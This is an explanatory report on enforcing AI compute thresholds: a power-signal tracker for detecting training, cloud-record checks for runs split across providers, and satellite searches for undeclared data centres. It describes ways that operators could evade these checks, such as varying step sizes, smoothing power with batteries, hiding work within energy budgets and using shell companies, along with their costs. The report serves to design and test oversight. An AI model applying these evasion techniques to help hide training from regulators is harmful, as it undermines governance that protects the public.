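Power equipment and other jobs blur the brief dip in power from a weight update when it is measured at the building's main supply. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) look for a slower signal that should still be detectable there. When thousands of chips pause together to combine their results after a training step, the building's power draw falls, then rises again as the next step begins, roughly once a second.

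The size of the drop depends on the system. Kimpson and colleagues used a grid-stability model from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), in which the draw falls by about 30 per cent. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger drop, in a 50,000-chip job that draws 35 megawatts while calculating and 7 while communicating. Chips running inference do not alternate in step like this, so their draw fluctuates at many frequencies at once.

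An analyst who splits the power reading into frequencies will therefore find a narrow peak near 1 hertz (one cycle a second) during training and a broad spread of frequencies during inference. But the peak moves as the training speed changes. Each training step has to wait for the slowest chip, so one overheating chip or congested network link can slow the whole job by tens of per cent, for tens of seconds to hours. Daily temperature changes shift the speed by another 1 or 2 per cent.

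A test that looks for a sharp peak at one frequency misses more training runs when their rhythm wanders. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, such a test caught 98 per cent of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 59 per cent when the rhythm typically wandered by 0.1 hertz and 23 per cent when it wandered by 0.4 hertz.

### How the tracker follows a moving line

Their alternative is a Viterbi tracker, a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave researchers use to follow a faint tone whose pitch changes. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures the power at 23 frequencies in each frame. The contrast L of a frequency is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its power to the frame's median power, so a contrast of 3 means about 20 times the median.

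The tracker then looks for the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency k in each. A path earns the contrast of every cell it passes through and loses one point for each frequency step it moves between frames. Its score is the average over n frames:

V = (1/n) × (Σ L(k_j, j) − Σ |k_j − k_{j−1}|)

Here j is the number of the frame. A small invented grid shows how this works. Each cell gives its contrast, followed in brackets by the best total that any path can have on reaching it:

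| Frequency | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0625 Hz | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 4 (7) | 0 (7) |
| 1.0000 Hz | 0 (0) | 1 (2) | 0 (4) | **3 (10)** |
| 0.9375 Hz | 1 (1) | **3 (5)** | **3 (8)** | 0 (8) |
| 0.8750 Hz | **3 (3)** | 0 (3) | 1 (5) | 0 (7) |

A path could reach the cell at 0.9375 hertz in frame 2 from the same row, with a total of 1, or from the row below, with a total of 3 minus 1 for the move, which is 2. The second is better, so the tracker adds 2 to the cell's own value of 3, for a total of 5. It fills in the whole grid this way, finds the highest total in the last frame, which is 10, and traces the path back through the cells in bold. The score is 10 / 4 = 2.5.

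The strongest single cell, the 4 in frame 3, is a burst of noise. A path that detoured through it would gain one point of contrast but lose points for two extra moves, for a total of 9. A test confined to one row would score even lower, at most 7.

The grid has about 10^49 possible paths, but the tracker needs fewer than 20,000 comparisons because it keeps only the best path to each cell. It finds a best path even in pure noise, so Kimpson and colleagues set a threshold that only 1 per cent of simulated buildings without a large training run would exceed. The tracker then detected every training run when the rhythm wandered by up to 0.4 hertz, and 96 per cent of them at 1.5 hertz, the largest wander they tried.

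The meter needs to take only two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. When each reading covered a full second, the rise and fall within a cycle largely cancelled out, and detection dropped to 32 per cent. An ordinary billing meter, which records a total every 15 or 30 minutes, is therefore too slow to be useful.

### How far the simulations can be trusted

These results come from simulated buildings. Ko and Zhu took their training figures from published measurements, but could not check the model against facility-scale data because companies keep it private. The inference model has weaker support because Kimpson and colleagues built it from descriptions of how inference services schedule requests and have not compared it with real recordings. If real inference is more rhythmic than their model, the false-alarm rate will be above 1 per cent.

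*Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) describes a year of measurements by Dominion, the utility that supplies Northern Virginia's data centres. The measurements showed an oscillation of about 0.4 hertz, which engineers first mistook for grid instability and later attributed to the computers' workload. This is some evidence that a meter outside a data centre can detect such a signal, though it doesn't test the tracker.

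Real training may also have a slower rhythm than the simulated training. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives the length of a training step as one to ten seconds. In a published recording that Jensen and colleagues used, the largest dips came about 22 seconds apart. The tracker searches between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz, so it could miss a rhythm with a period longer than about 3.3 seconds. An inspector can search for slower rhythms by using longer frames, but the tracker then follows changes less closely.

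### The cost of hiding

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm, at a total of 46 settings. At 43 of those settings, the tracker still detected at least 95 per cent of five-minute recordings. The only type of disguise that often worked was varying the amount of work in each step, which left no regular rhythm to follow. Its strongest version hid 73 per cent of the recordings without slowing the chips.

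A large training run lasts for weeks, however, so an inspector can combine many weak pieces of evidence. For each five-minute recording, the inspector works out p, the share of simulated recordings without a large training run that score at least as high, and turns it into a factor:

e = 1 / (2√p)

A recording that scores in the top 1 per cent gives a factor of 5, and an average one gives about 0.7. The inspector multiplies the factors as they come in and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. If no training is happening in the building, the factors average 1. If the recordings are also independent, the product has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching 1,000, however long the inspector watches. Of 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, three produced an alarm.

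Against the strongest disguise, this test caught 44 per cent of runs within an hour and 87 per cent within a day. Monitoring for longer would catch few of the other 13 per cent, because the factors for nearly all of those runs do not grow on average.

The disguise also has a price. Large steps give diminishing returns, because a step that averages over more data points in a slightly better direction but is still only one step. A standard approximation of the progress from a step that uses an amount of data B is:

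progress = B / (B + B_noise)

B_noise is a property of the model and its data. A step whose batch size B is half of B_noise makes a third of the possible progress. A step with eight times as much data uses eight times the computing but makes four fifths of the possible progress, only 2.4 times as much. An operator who makes some steps much larger than usual therefore wastes computing.

To measure how much computing the disguise wastes, Kimpson and colleagues trained a small language model of 30 million weights with and without it. One version of the disguise needed 267 per cent more computing to reach the same result. The other needed 93 per cent more, or 81 per cent after the researchers retuned the training to suit it. The first version was also easier to detect, since the day-long test caught all of its runs within six hours, so a sensible evader would choose the second.

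Enforcers can often judge a detector better by the minimum extra computing needed to evade it than by its detection rate. Varying the work hid 88 per cent of recordings from the simple fixed-frequency tests with no loss of speed, whereas hiding from the tracker nearly doubles the computing required.

Whether that deters anyone depends on what limits their training. A smuggler with a fixed stock of chips would get about half as much useful training from them. A developer who can wait would lose less, because better algorithms would make up for the 93 per cent in about eight months at the rate of progress Ho and colleagues estimated.

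The measure is misleading if it includes disguises that fail. Gargiulo and Kulp's four disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent, but their classifier detected the disguise with the 28 per cent reduction every time. The LoRA disguise, the only one that often evaded detection, reduced speed by 34 to 69 per cent, so a job would take 1.5 to 3.3 times as long.

Any such overhead is only the lowest that researchers have found so far, and a better disguise may reduce it. Kimpson and colleagues measured theirs on a model thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. Their formula predicts a lower overhead where B_noise is large, 53 per cent in one case, so hiding could require less overhead at frontier scale. Detection could also improve. When they scored all paths through the grid together instead of only the best one, they detected the strongest disguise in 36 per cent of five-minute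 recordings, up from 28 per cent.

### Why power is a poor measure of quantity

A power meter is much better at recognising training than at establishing how much a developer has computed, which is what a compute threshold depends on. A chip's energy use is the number of operations multiplied by the energy per operation, and a meter records only the product. Kimpson and colleagues found in their companion paper, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, that the energy per operation on an Nvidia A100 varied about 25-fold with the number format and the data.

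An operator could therefore do its declared work in an economical way and spend the saved energy on hidden work. The researchers built pairs of runs that used the same total energy, one honest and one cheating. The cheating runs hid work equal to as much as 41 per cent of what the chip could have done in that time. In the worst case they calculated, the meter could not rule out 116 per cent, a figure that can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster number format. Further knowledge brings the limit down, with each row of the table adding to the ones above:

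| What the inspector knows besides the power draw | Hidden work that remains possible, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% |
| The energy that the declared work needs, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 34% |
| That any hidden work resembles a typical language model's | 7.1% |
| That the chip was in use throughout | 5.9% |

Inspectors can achieve only the first row's result today, because nobody has a deployable way to determine a chip's clock speed independently. If the clock speed is unknown, re-running the work leaves the limit near 100 per cent. The researchers suggest that an antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock signal. The last two rows also depend on assumptions about the evader that an inspector may be unable to confirm.

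If the same 5.9 per cent share applied to a cluster of 32,000 H100s, which nobody has tested, the operator could hide about 6 × 10^25 operations a year, several times the EU threshold. An enforcer can use a power meter to detect unauthorised training, but will need other evidence to calculate the total number of operations.

### Lawful work with a similar rhythm

A regular rhythm in a building's power use does not prove that it is training a model. Kimpson and colleagues tested three classifiers on simulated loads that produced no trained model, including a repetitive non-AI program, inference requests that arrived at regular intervals, and the cycling of a chip's own power controls. Every classifier flagged at least 97 per cent of the recordings of each load. A better algorithm cannot fix this, because two jobs with identical power patterns cannot be distinguished from the power reading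 alone. Bulk inference, such as running a model on a large set of test questions, could also produce a regular rhythm.

The power controls are probably the least serious problem in a large building. The controls on different chips cycle independently, so their fluctuations partly cancel and the total grows only with the square root of the number of chips. Chips in a training job change their power draw together, so their combined signal grows in proportion to the number of chips. In a cluster of 10,000 chips, the fluctuation from the controls would be about 100 times that of one chip, while the training signal would be 10,000 times that of one chip.

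An inspector can also list the known regular patterns in a building's power use and discount them, as gravitational-wave researchers do with interference from their own equipment. This requires access to the building before monitoring starts. The inspector also has to keep the list secret, because an operator who knew it could try to disguise training as one of those patterns.

When a building has permission to do some training, the tracker will detect that training too, and it can't determine whether the line comes from a small permitted job or a large forbidden one. A probe on a few of the chips could show whether those chips are training or running inference. Regular inference may repeat at the same rate as training, but it has no weight update, the part of the signal that Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier recognised best.

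### Batteries between the chips and the meter

A battery that charges during each pause and discharges during each burst of calculation can flatten a building's power draw. A battery large enough to remove the rhythm entirely would defeat a meter at the main supply without slowing training, but the operator would have to pay for the equipment, the wear and the energy lost in each cycle.

An enforcer can't treat such a battery as evidence of cheating, because grid companies want data centres to smooth their demand. In *Emerging Performance Requirements Utility Perspective*, a presentation on the utility Southern Company's rules, Fuller explains that regular swings in demand can set off oscillations across the power system. According to Cheerla and Yogarathnam, Southern Company limits a facility's swings to 10 megawatts between 0.1 and 5 hertz, a range that includes the tracker's entire search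 band.

The signal can still be detected under a limit of this kind. The tracker compares the line with the fluctuations around it, so smoothing that shrinks both equally should make little difference until both fall below the meter's own noise. Smoothing aimed at the rhythm's frequency reduces detection more. In the simulations, a filter that removed nearly all of the signal near the middle of the band cut the detection rate to between 45 and 63 per cent.

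If a battery serving the whole site fully smooths its power draw, the inspector can put the meter between the battery and the chips, where the draw still rises and falls. A meter on the battery would also work, because the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training. Smoothing inside each rack is harder to deal with, because the inspector would need a meter in every rack instead of one for the building. At 72 chips to a rack, a cluster of 32,000 chips would need about 440 of them. Jensen and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt prototype that turns an 80 per cent drop in a rack's power into a gradual change over 30 seconds or more, and *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) calls rack-level storage "technically mature and effective".

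### When an inspector cannot get in

Someone has to install each of these meters, seal it and check that it is still in place. Gargiulo and Kulp expect their probe to require continuous monitoring on site. The inspector also has to confirm that no second cable or on-site generator supplies the chips with unmetered power, which means inspecting the building's wiring as well as its computers. BIS had 25 enforcement officials abroad in 2026, so it could do this at only a few foreign sites unless the host government or an independent auditor did most of the work. Operators will seldom volunteer access, but a government could make it a condition of a chip licence. The enforcer can meter only the buildings it knows about, and finding others requires searching satellite images and grid records.

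If an operator allows a network connection but no visit, an inspector could still use the timed puzzles of Monfared and colleagues, which do not require trusting the machine. In their memory test on an H100 chip, with 60 gigabytes of test data, the answers took more than 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the computer's main memory than when it was on the chip. The difference was still clear when they ran the test remotely.

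A language model with 72 billion weights needed so much memory that it pushed some of the test data off the chip, and the resulting delay revealed the model. An operator could pass the test by keeping the data in place, but its own model would then have little memory left and would run more slowly. The test uses almost no power and hardly slows other work, but it occupies most of the chip's memory by design, so it would interfere with a large lawful model.

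Monfared and colleagues propose making the puzzle's answer depend on small rounding differences between chip models, to stop an operator from handing the puzzle to a different machine. Two chips of the same model would round the same way, so the operator could still use a spare H100 to answer for a busy one. Monfared and colleagues have not measured how often the test would miss hidden work or wrongly flag an honest operator, and an enforcer would need both figures before relying on it.

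## Finding split training runs and undeclared sites

Meters, probes and timed puzzles test one known site at a time, so they can miss a training run that a developer has divided among several accounts, providers or buildings. They also miss any training in an undeclared data centre. An enforcer has to combine different companies' records to find divided runs, and search from outside to find undeclared sites.

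### Splitting a run like a bank deposit

US banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, so some people with money to hide make several smaller ones. Investigators call this structuring, and US law makes it a crime even if the money was earned legally. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) applies the same idea to computing and describes three classes of compute structuring. In sequential splitting, each job continues training the model from where the previous job stopped, perhaps under another account or at another provider. In parallel splitting, several jobs run at once and exchange updates. In masking, the customer makes training look like something else, such as inference or a weather simulation. Seferis and Fist consider sequential splitting the most practical for an evader, because the training hardly changes.

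Their method of detection rests on five assumptions about cloud computing:

| Assumption | Why detection depends on it |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten cloud providers can run frontier training | Only a few companies need to keep and share records |
| Providers can record each job's hardware, duration, network traffic and energy use | They can estimate a job's size without reading the customer's code |
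| Providers know who their customers are | Someone can add up all of a customer's jobs |
| Providers report large jobs to each other or to a central body | The sum can include jobs at different providers |
| Developers want a finished model within about 18 months | The detector can ignore very slow training |

The procedure then has four steps:

1. The provider compares each job with three limits, on its total operations, its operations per second and the bandwidth between its machines. A job that exceeds all three, or that the customer declares as training, counts as "training". A job that exceeds only one or two counts as "potentially training".
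2. For each customer, the regulator takes the jobs that passed step 1 and ran one after another. It adds up their operations and divides by the total time. If the sum exceeds the legal threshold, or the average speed exceeds a set limit, an inspector looks at the customer.
3. The regulator does the same for jobs that ran at the same time, but adds them together only if they exchanged more than a set amount of data.
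4. It repeats the test on sequential and parallel jobs combined, in case the customer used both methods.

In step 1, the limit on total operations must be far below the legal threshold, because a job may be only part of a run. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24, which about 320 H100s can reach in three months. Exceeding a single limit is enough, because masking can add decoy work to a job but can't remove the operations that training needs.

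They would set the speed limit so low that a frontier model would take at least three or four years to train. A run of 10^26 operations spread over three years averages about 10^18 operations a second, or the output of roughly 2,600 H100s.

### Three jobs at three providers

Suppose a developer rents 12,800 H100s from one provider for three months, then the same number from a second provider, and then from a third:

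| Provider | Months | Job's total (FLOP) | Customer's running total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–3 | 4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| B | 4–6 | 4 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| C | 7–9 | 4 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |

No single provider sees a job above 10^26. If all three report to one regulator under the same customer identifier, the running total passes the threshold halfway through the third job. The procedure also covers jobs booked but not yet started, so the regulator could flag the run when the developer reserves the chips at provider C.

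The speed test would prompt an inspection even sooner, at the first job, because each job runs at about 5 × 10^18 operations a second, five times the limit. But the inspector would find a job of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the thresholds in California and New York, and would need the linked records to see that the developer has crossed them.

The speed test would also flag many innocent customers. A company that runs a chatbot on 3,000 H100s exceeds the limit every day, and step 1 would label its work "potentially training". Step 2 doesn't check whether successive jobs belong to the same model, so a laboratory that trained a hundred separate models of 10^24 FLOP would also reach 10^26 FLOP. Seferis and Fist accept these false alarms because they expect only a few companies to work at this scale. That seems optimistic now that many businesses run large models for customers. A workload classifier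 like Rahman and Tajdari's could identify some of the inference work, so that inspectors don't have to review it.

Seferis and Fist argue for the procedure but do not test it on real cloud records. They note that public collections of such records contain nothing like frontier training.

### Whether the assumptions hold

Even if fewer than ten companies could host a whole frontier run, a developer could split the run among smaller providers. A few hundred chips are enough to host a part, so the duty to keep records has to apply to providers of that size. Large computing capacity is also becoming more widespread. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan 2026, Carnegie Endowment) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gives the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips at a Japanese provider. A B200 is a little more than twice as fast as an H100, so those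 chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about three months.

Some developers own their data centres instead of renting capacity from a cloud provider. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes counting a company's internal use in the same way as rented capacity, so that developers cannot avoid the rules by using their own data centres.

Shared records hardly exist yet. Seferis and Fist say the main obstacle is political, since the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on a common procedure. President Biden's order, since revoked, would have required US providers to report large training runs by foreign customers. The November 2026 BIS rule doesn't fill the gap, because its threshold is based on capacity, not a customer's total across providers.

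To protect privacy, Seferis and Fist suggest that providers report customer identifiers instead of legal names. This works only if every provider gives the same customer the same identifier. If the identifier is derived from a company registration number, two subsidiaries of one parent will look unrelated. So someone has to trace each customer to its ultimate owner before replacing the name, using the kind of ownership search that exporters run on chip buyers.

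The procedure starts from a customer's identity, so a false identity does the most damage. Suppose the developer in the example used three shell companies, and an ownership search has an 80 per cent chance of connecting each of the second and third companies to the first. The regulator needs both connections for the linked total to exceed 10^26, and the chance of finding both is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. If it instead investigates any linked total above 5 × 10^25, one connection is enough and the chance rises to 96 per cent. This calculation treats the searches as independent, but one skilled formation agent could hide both connections. Setting the alarm level well below the legal threshold can therefore make up for some identification errors, though it also adds lawful customers to the list.

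A speed limit that makes a training run take three years gives less protection each year because algorithms improve. Seferis and Fist regard three years as "effectively safe" because the rest of the field will have moved on by then. But they also cite Ho and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress, which is about threefold a year, or 27-fold over three years. If nobody lowered the speed limit in that time, a customer just below it could train in about six weeks a model that would originally have taken three years. Seferis and Fist therefore recommend revising the limit regularly.

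### The debate over identifying cloud customers

*Governing Through the Cloud* compares cloud providers with banks and airlines, which already verify identities and keep records for governments. But the debate in Washington over know-your-customer (KYC) rules for the cloud is mostly about whether Chinese companies should be able to rent American chips at all.

Six months before the BIS rule, Tan set out the arguments for and against restricting chip rental. The main argument for restrictions is that it makes little sense to ban the sale of a chip but allow its rental. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre, and Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities had sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries. Supporters also expect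 restrictions to give Washington more leverage in trade talks, because a Chinese company that can rent the best chips has less reason to want a licence to buy weaker ones.

Opponents answer that the United States can use this threat only once, and that China could retaliate by restricting rare earths, as it did in 2025. Customer checks also cost providers money and may push data centres in Southeast Asia towards Chinese chips. Host governments dislike American rules for data centres on their soil, and BIS has too few people to supervise the checks.

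Some opponents also doubt the scale of the problem. Tan reports the argument that INF Tech's chips were enough to fine-tune frontier models but orders of magnitude too few to train new ones. That may be true of the largest models, but INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about two months. They also have roughly seven times the capacity that BIS now treats as significant.

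Another argument for open access is that it lets the United States watch Chinese developers. Cloud providers generally say they don't monitor customers' work, but they have the technical means to do so, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the government to collect information on foreigners abroad from US providers. If Chinese companies move to Chinese-made chips, American intelligence agencies lose this source of information. Tan leaves open how valuable the information is.

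It is probably least useful for the companies of most interest. Tan thinks that Chinese firms prefer data centres in third countries to those in the US because the US government can collect less information there. A locally owned provider in Malaysia is also harder to reach with an American legal order than Amazon or Microsoft.

Much of this debate conflates identifying customers with excluding them. The intelligence argument is a reason to let Chinese companies rent chips, but not anonymously, since identified customers are easier to watch. Bans also make customer records less reliable because they give companies a strong reason to rent through shell companies. An enforcer who mainly wants to add up the parts of split training runs would prefer to identify every customer and ban few. But the US government also wants to slow China's AI development, which records alone cannot do.

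The Remote Access Security Act, which had passed the House of Representatives again by May 2026, would extend export controls to rentals both abroad and inside the United States. Tan supports covering both because customers shut out of one would consider moving to the other. *Governing Through the Cloud* similarly argues that oversight needs to be multilateral to stop work from moving to the countries with the weakest rules.

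To limit the burden, Tan suggests starting with strict checks on Entity List companies and their affiliates, and auditing any renter that exceeds a compute threshold. If each provider applied the threshold only to its own records, it would miss the customer in the example who rents from three providers, so the audits also need a shared total of each renter's compute across providers.

### Training across many small sites

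Seferis and Fist note that their procedure can't handle parallel jobs that exchange almost no data. More generally, spreading training over many small sites weakens any rule that applies only to large clusters.

The strictest response comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Rahman's employer. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would make owners register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which is two ordinary servers. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes also requiring registration for any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the total for 16 H100s. Memory limits the size of the model a site can work on, and this second threshold would cover clusters that stay under the computing-power threshold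 but have far more memory than 16 H100s.

In MIRI's simulation, the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and multiplies the number of sites needed by five. Both figures are uncertain because the simulation extrapolates from published experiments to untested sizes. The burden on honest owners is easier to predict. A register that starts at two servers would include many universities and ordinary companies, and a regulator would need many more staff, or very good software, to check it.

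Other countermeasures don't depend on the size of a site. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing alongside the limits on memory and computing. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), whistleblower programmes and chain-of-custody checks, which follow each chip from one holder to the next, should keep working when training is split over small clusters.

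Financial records are useful because splitting up the chips doesn't reduce their total cost. At $300,000 per eight-chip server, 32,000 chips cost $1.2 billion. A developer can buy them through fifty companies, but the money usually comes from a common source, which a bank or tax authority may be able to trace. The software that links chip buyers by shared directors and addresses can also link payers.

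Whistleblowing becomes more likely as an operation grows. If 100 people know about a hidden run and each independently has a 0.2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is 18 per cent. With 1,000 people it is 86 per cent. MIRI expects a dispersed network to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and concludes that the operators could not keep all the technicians quiet. But a technician who services one server may not know what it is for, so the number who know enough to report anything could be much smaller.

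MIRI also wants inspectors to be able to visit suspected sites at short notice, because evidence found at one site could expose the rest of the network. It considers a secret network "highly unlikely" to survive all these measures together. In making that judgement, MIRI assumes a treaty under which governments have already located most existing chips, and no such treaty exists.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) takes seriously a more basic objection from the scholar Mueller, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of the world's computers. Mueller's conclusion follows if ordinary computers are good enough for frontier training. But as long as developers need specialised chips from a few manufacturers, a regulator can track those chips and ignore ordinary computers. The paper nonetheless warns that frontier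 training could become harder to detect within a decade.

### What a large data centre looks like from outside

A developer with an undeclared data centre does not appear in any provider's records, but the building needs conspicuous cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a site that draws 50 megawatts has to get rid of about 50 megawatts of heat.

The research group Epoch AI maps AI data centres, and its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories: cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that analysts can recognise such features in images where each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less, though smaller fans are only recognisable in sharper images.

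Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. One pass over Malaysia, which covers about 330,000 square kilometres, would cost at least $5 million. Epoch AI therefore often starts with free, blurrier images, which still show newly cleared land, and buys sharp ones only for promising places. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched images of the county and found large buildings on freshly cleared land. They confirmed this was the site by comparing the buildings with those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

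The cooling equipment also shows roughly how much computing a site can do. Epoch AI estimates each unit's capacity from its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans, and then calculates the power of the computers:

computer power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The towers' water flow, listed in a permit, converts to almost the same number. Epoch AI expects its estimates of computer power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 per cent of the time. If it estimates a site at 100 megawatts, enough for about 83,000 H100s, the true number could easily be from 60,000 to 117,000. Mistaking one type of cooler for another causes larger errors,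 and once led Epoch AI to an impossible estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for a single Microsoft building.

Infrared images can show whether a site is in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests looking for buildings that stay at nearly the same temperature all day because their chips run continuously. It cautions that satellites probably can't tell AI data centres from other data centres, and may confuse data centres with other industrial buildings.

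Grid connections narrow the search further. According to MIRI's draft treaty, transmission lines to aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which need about as much power as large data centres, are visible even in public images. Utilities know which customers draw a large, steady load, and governments may share electricity data more readily than other intelligence. A data centre could also use a smelter's grid connection, so one option in the draft is to send inspectors to every smelter to confirm that it still makes aluminium.

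Building permits often contain more detail than images. A data centre usually needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application may give their number and size, the address, the owner and even blueprints. Epoch AI uses AI tools to search local permit databases. But a developer with something to hide may file misleading documents or none, and many countries don't publish permits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using suppliers' records too, since a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips.

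Satellite images can expose false declarations as well as missing ones. FAS compared company announcements with images of a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and of xAI's Colossus in Memphis, and found inconsistencies. In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that images reveal little about the number and type of chips or their power use. Epoch AI's results weaken the argument about power, but the type of chip is usually still a guess based on the owner's known purchases. Even with a perfect image, an enforcer may not know who rents the chips.

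### What image recognition adds

Searching a whole country for data centres requires software, because a person can only examine an area about the size of a county. An image classifier learns from pictures of known data centres and ordinary buildings, then scores each building in a new area. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports results for one such tool, published by Joshua Clymer in 2025. The tool detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to estimate how often it misses small data centres, since a tool that detects half of them would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen.

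The physical equipment gives a better reason to expect trouble with small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes, measured in H100s or their equivalent:

| Chips | Power | Visible cooling | Data centres of at least this size worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
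| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning equipment | 10,000–30,000 |

An undeclared site that draws 10 megawatts has cooling equipment that looks too big for its building. The chips fit into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3 per cent of US commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. If a site draws only 0.1 megawatts, nothing looks unusual from outside, and millions of ordinary businesses use as much electricity.

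A site just under 10 megawatts would need about ten months to reach 10^26 FLOP, and a site with 1,000 H100s would need eight years. But the same 1,000 chips could pass the EU's threshold in ten months. Satellite searches are therefore better suited to enforcing the American state laws than the European one. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the smallest site that can pass a given threshold keeps shrinking.

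False alarms limit the classifier too. In a hypothetical region with 200,000 commercial buildings and five undeclared data centres, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would mean about 2,000 wrongly flagged buildings. An enforcer could remove most of them by checking for a large grid connection and a permit, then pay for sharper images of the rest. The classifier is useful as a cheap first filter because the later checks, which cost more per building, then cover far fewer buildings.

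Public searches are still far from complete. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its map covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. It acknowledges that sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant share. The unmapped capacity isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI gives priority to large sites and has concentrated on the United States.

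Ownership records also give an upper limit on the size of a secret cluster. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced chips to the companies that own them. Many of the other 4.5 million belong to smaller companies that an investigator could identify, which leaves perhaps a million unaccounted for. This limit is loose, since a million chips is about thirty times as many as a three-month run of 10^26 FLOP needs.

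These figures all describe sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that someone could deliberately hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult. They note that the 10-megawatt limit comes from a single public study and that intelligence agencies may do better. As the compute limit is lowered, they expect finding hidden sites to fail first, before monitoring known sites or tracking new chips. Reliable tracking of new chips would make the search much easier, because inspectors would have to find the existing undeclared chips only once, and nobody could add new ones unnoticed.

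## Testing and updating detectors as evasion changes

Any detector trained on examples, whether it analyzes chip counters, buyers or satellite images, misses more violations when evaders find a method the examples don't cover. How much this matters depends on how quickly the enforcer responds.

Suppose a detector normally catches 98 per cent of hidden training runs. Every six months a new way of hiding appears, which cuts the rate to 50 per cent until the enforcer responds. If T is the time between new methods and r is the response time, the average detection rate in per cent is:

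average = 98 − (98 − 50) × r / T

A three-month response gives an average of 74 per cent, and a one-month response gives 90 per cent. With a three-month response, making the detector perfect against known methods would raise the average only to 75 per cent. Buyers should therefore ask how quickly the supplier can deliver a tested update, as well as how accurate the detector is today.

Even these averages are optimistic, because evaders can choose when to start. An evader could fit a three-month training run entirely within a three-month gap. If the enforcer updated the detector after one month instead, it would cover the last two months of the run. The enforcer can also apply the updated detector to stored readings, which evaders can no longer change, and catch runs that finished before the update was ready.

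### How quickly detectors age in other fields

Workload classifiers are too new to have a record of ageing, but malware detectors have a long one. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, collected more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. They trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested them on later ones. One of their best detectors aged like this:

| Apps tested | Malware missed | Harmless apps wrongly flagged |
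|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 2% | 3% |
| 2016–17 | 51% | 2% |
| 2018–25 | 64% | 1% |

The detector's false alarms became rarer while it missed most of the malware, so someone who watched only the alarms would have thought it was improving. Its performance declined unevenly, dropping sharply between 2016 and 2017, partly recovering from 2019 to 2022, and dropping again in 2024.

Detectors can become less effective within months. *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024) reports a test in which models trained on data from July and early August caught 60 to 75 per cent of malware in October, while models trained on September's data caught more than 95 per cent.

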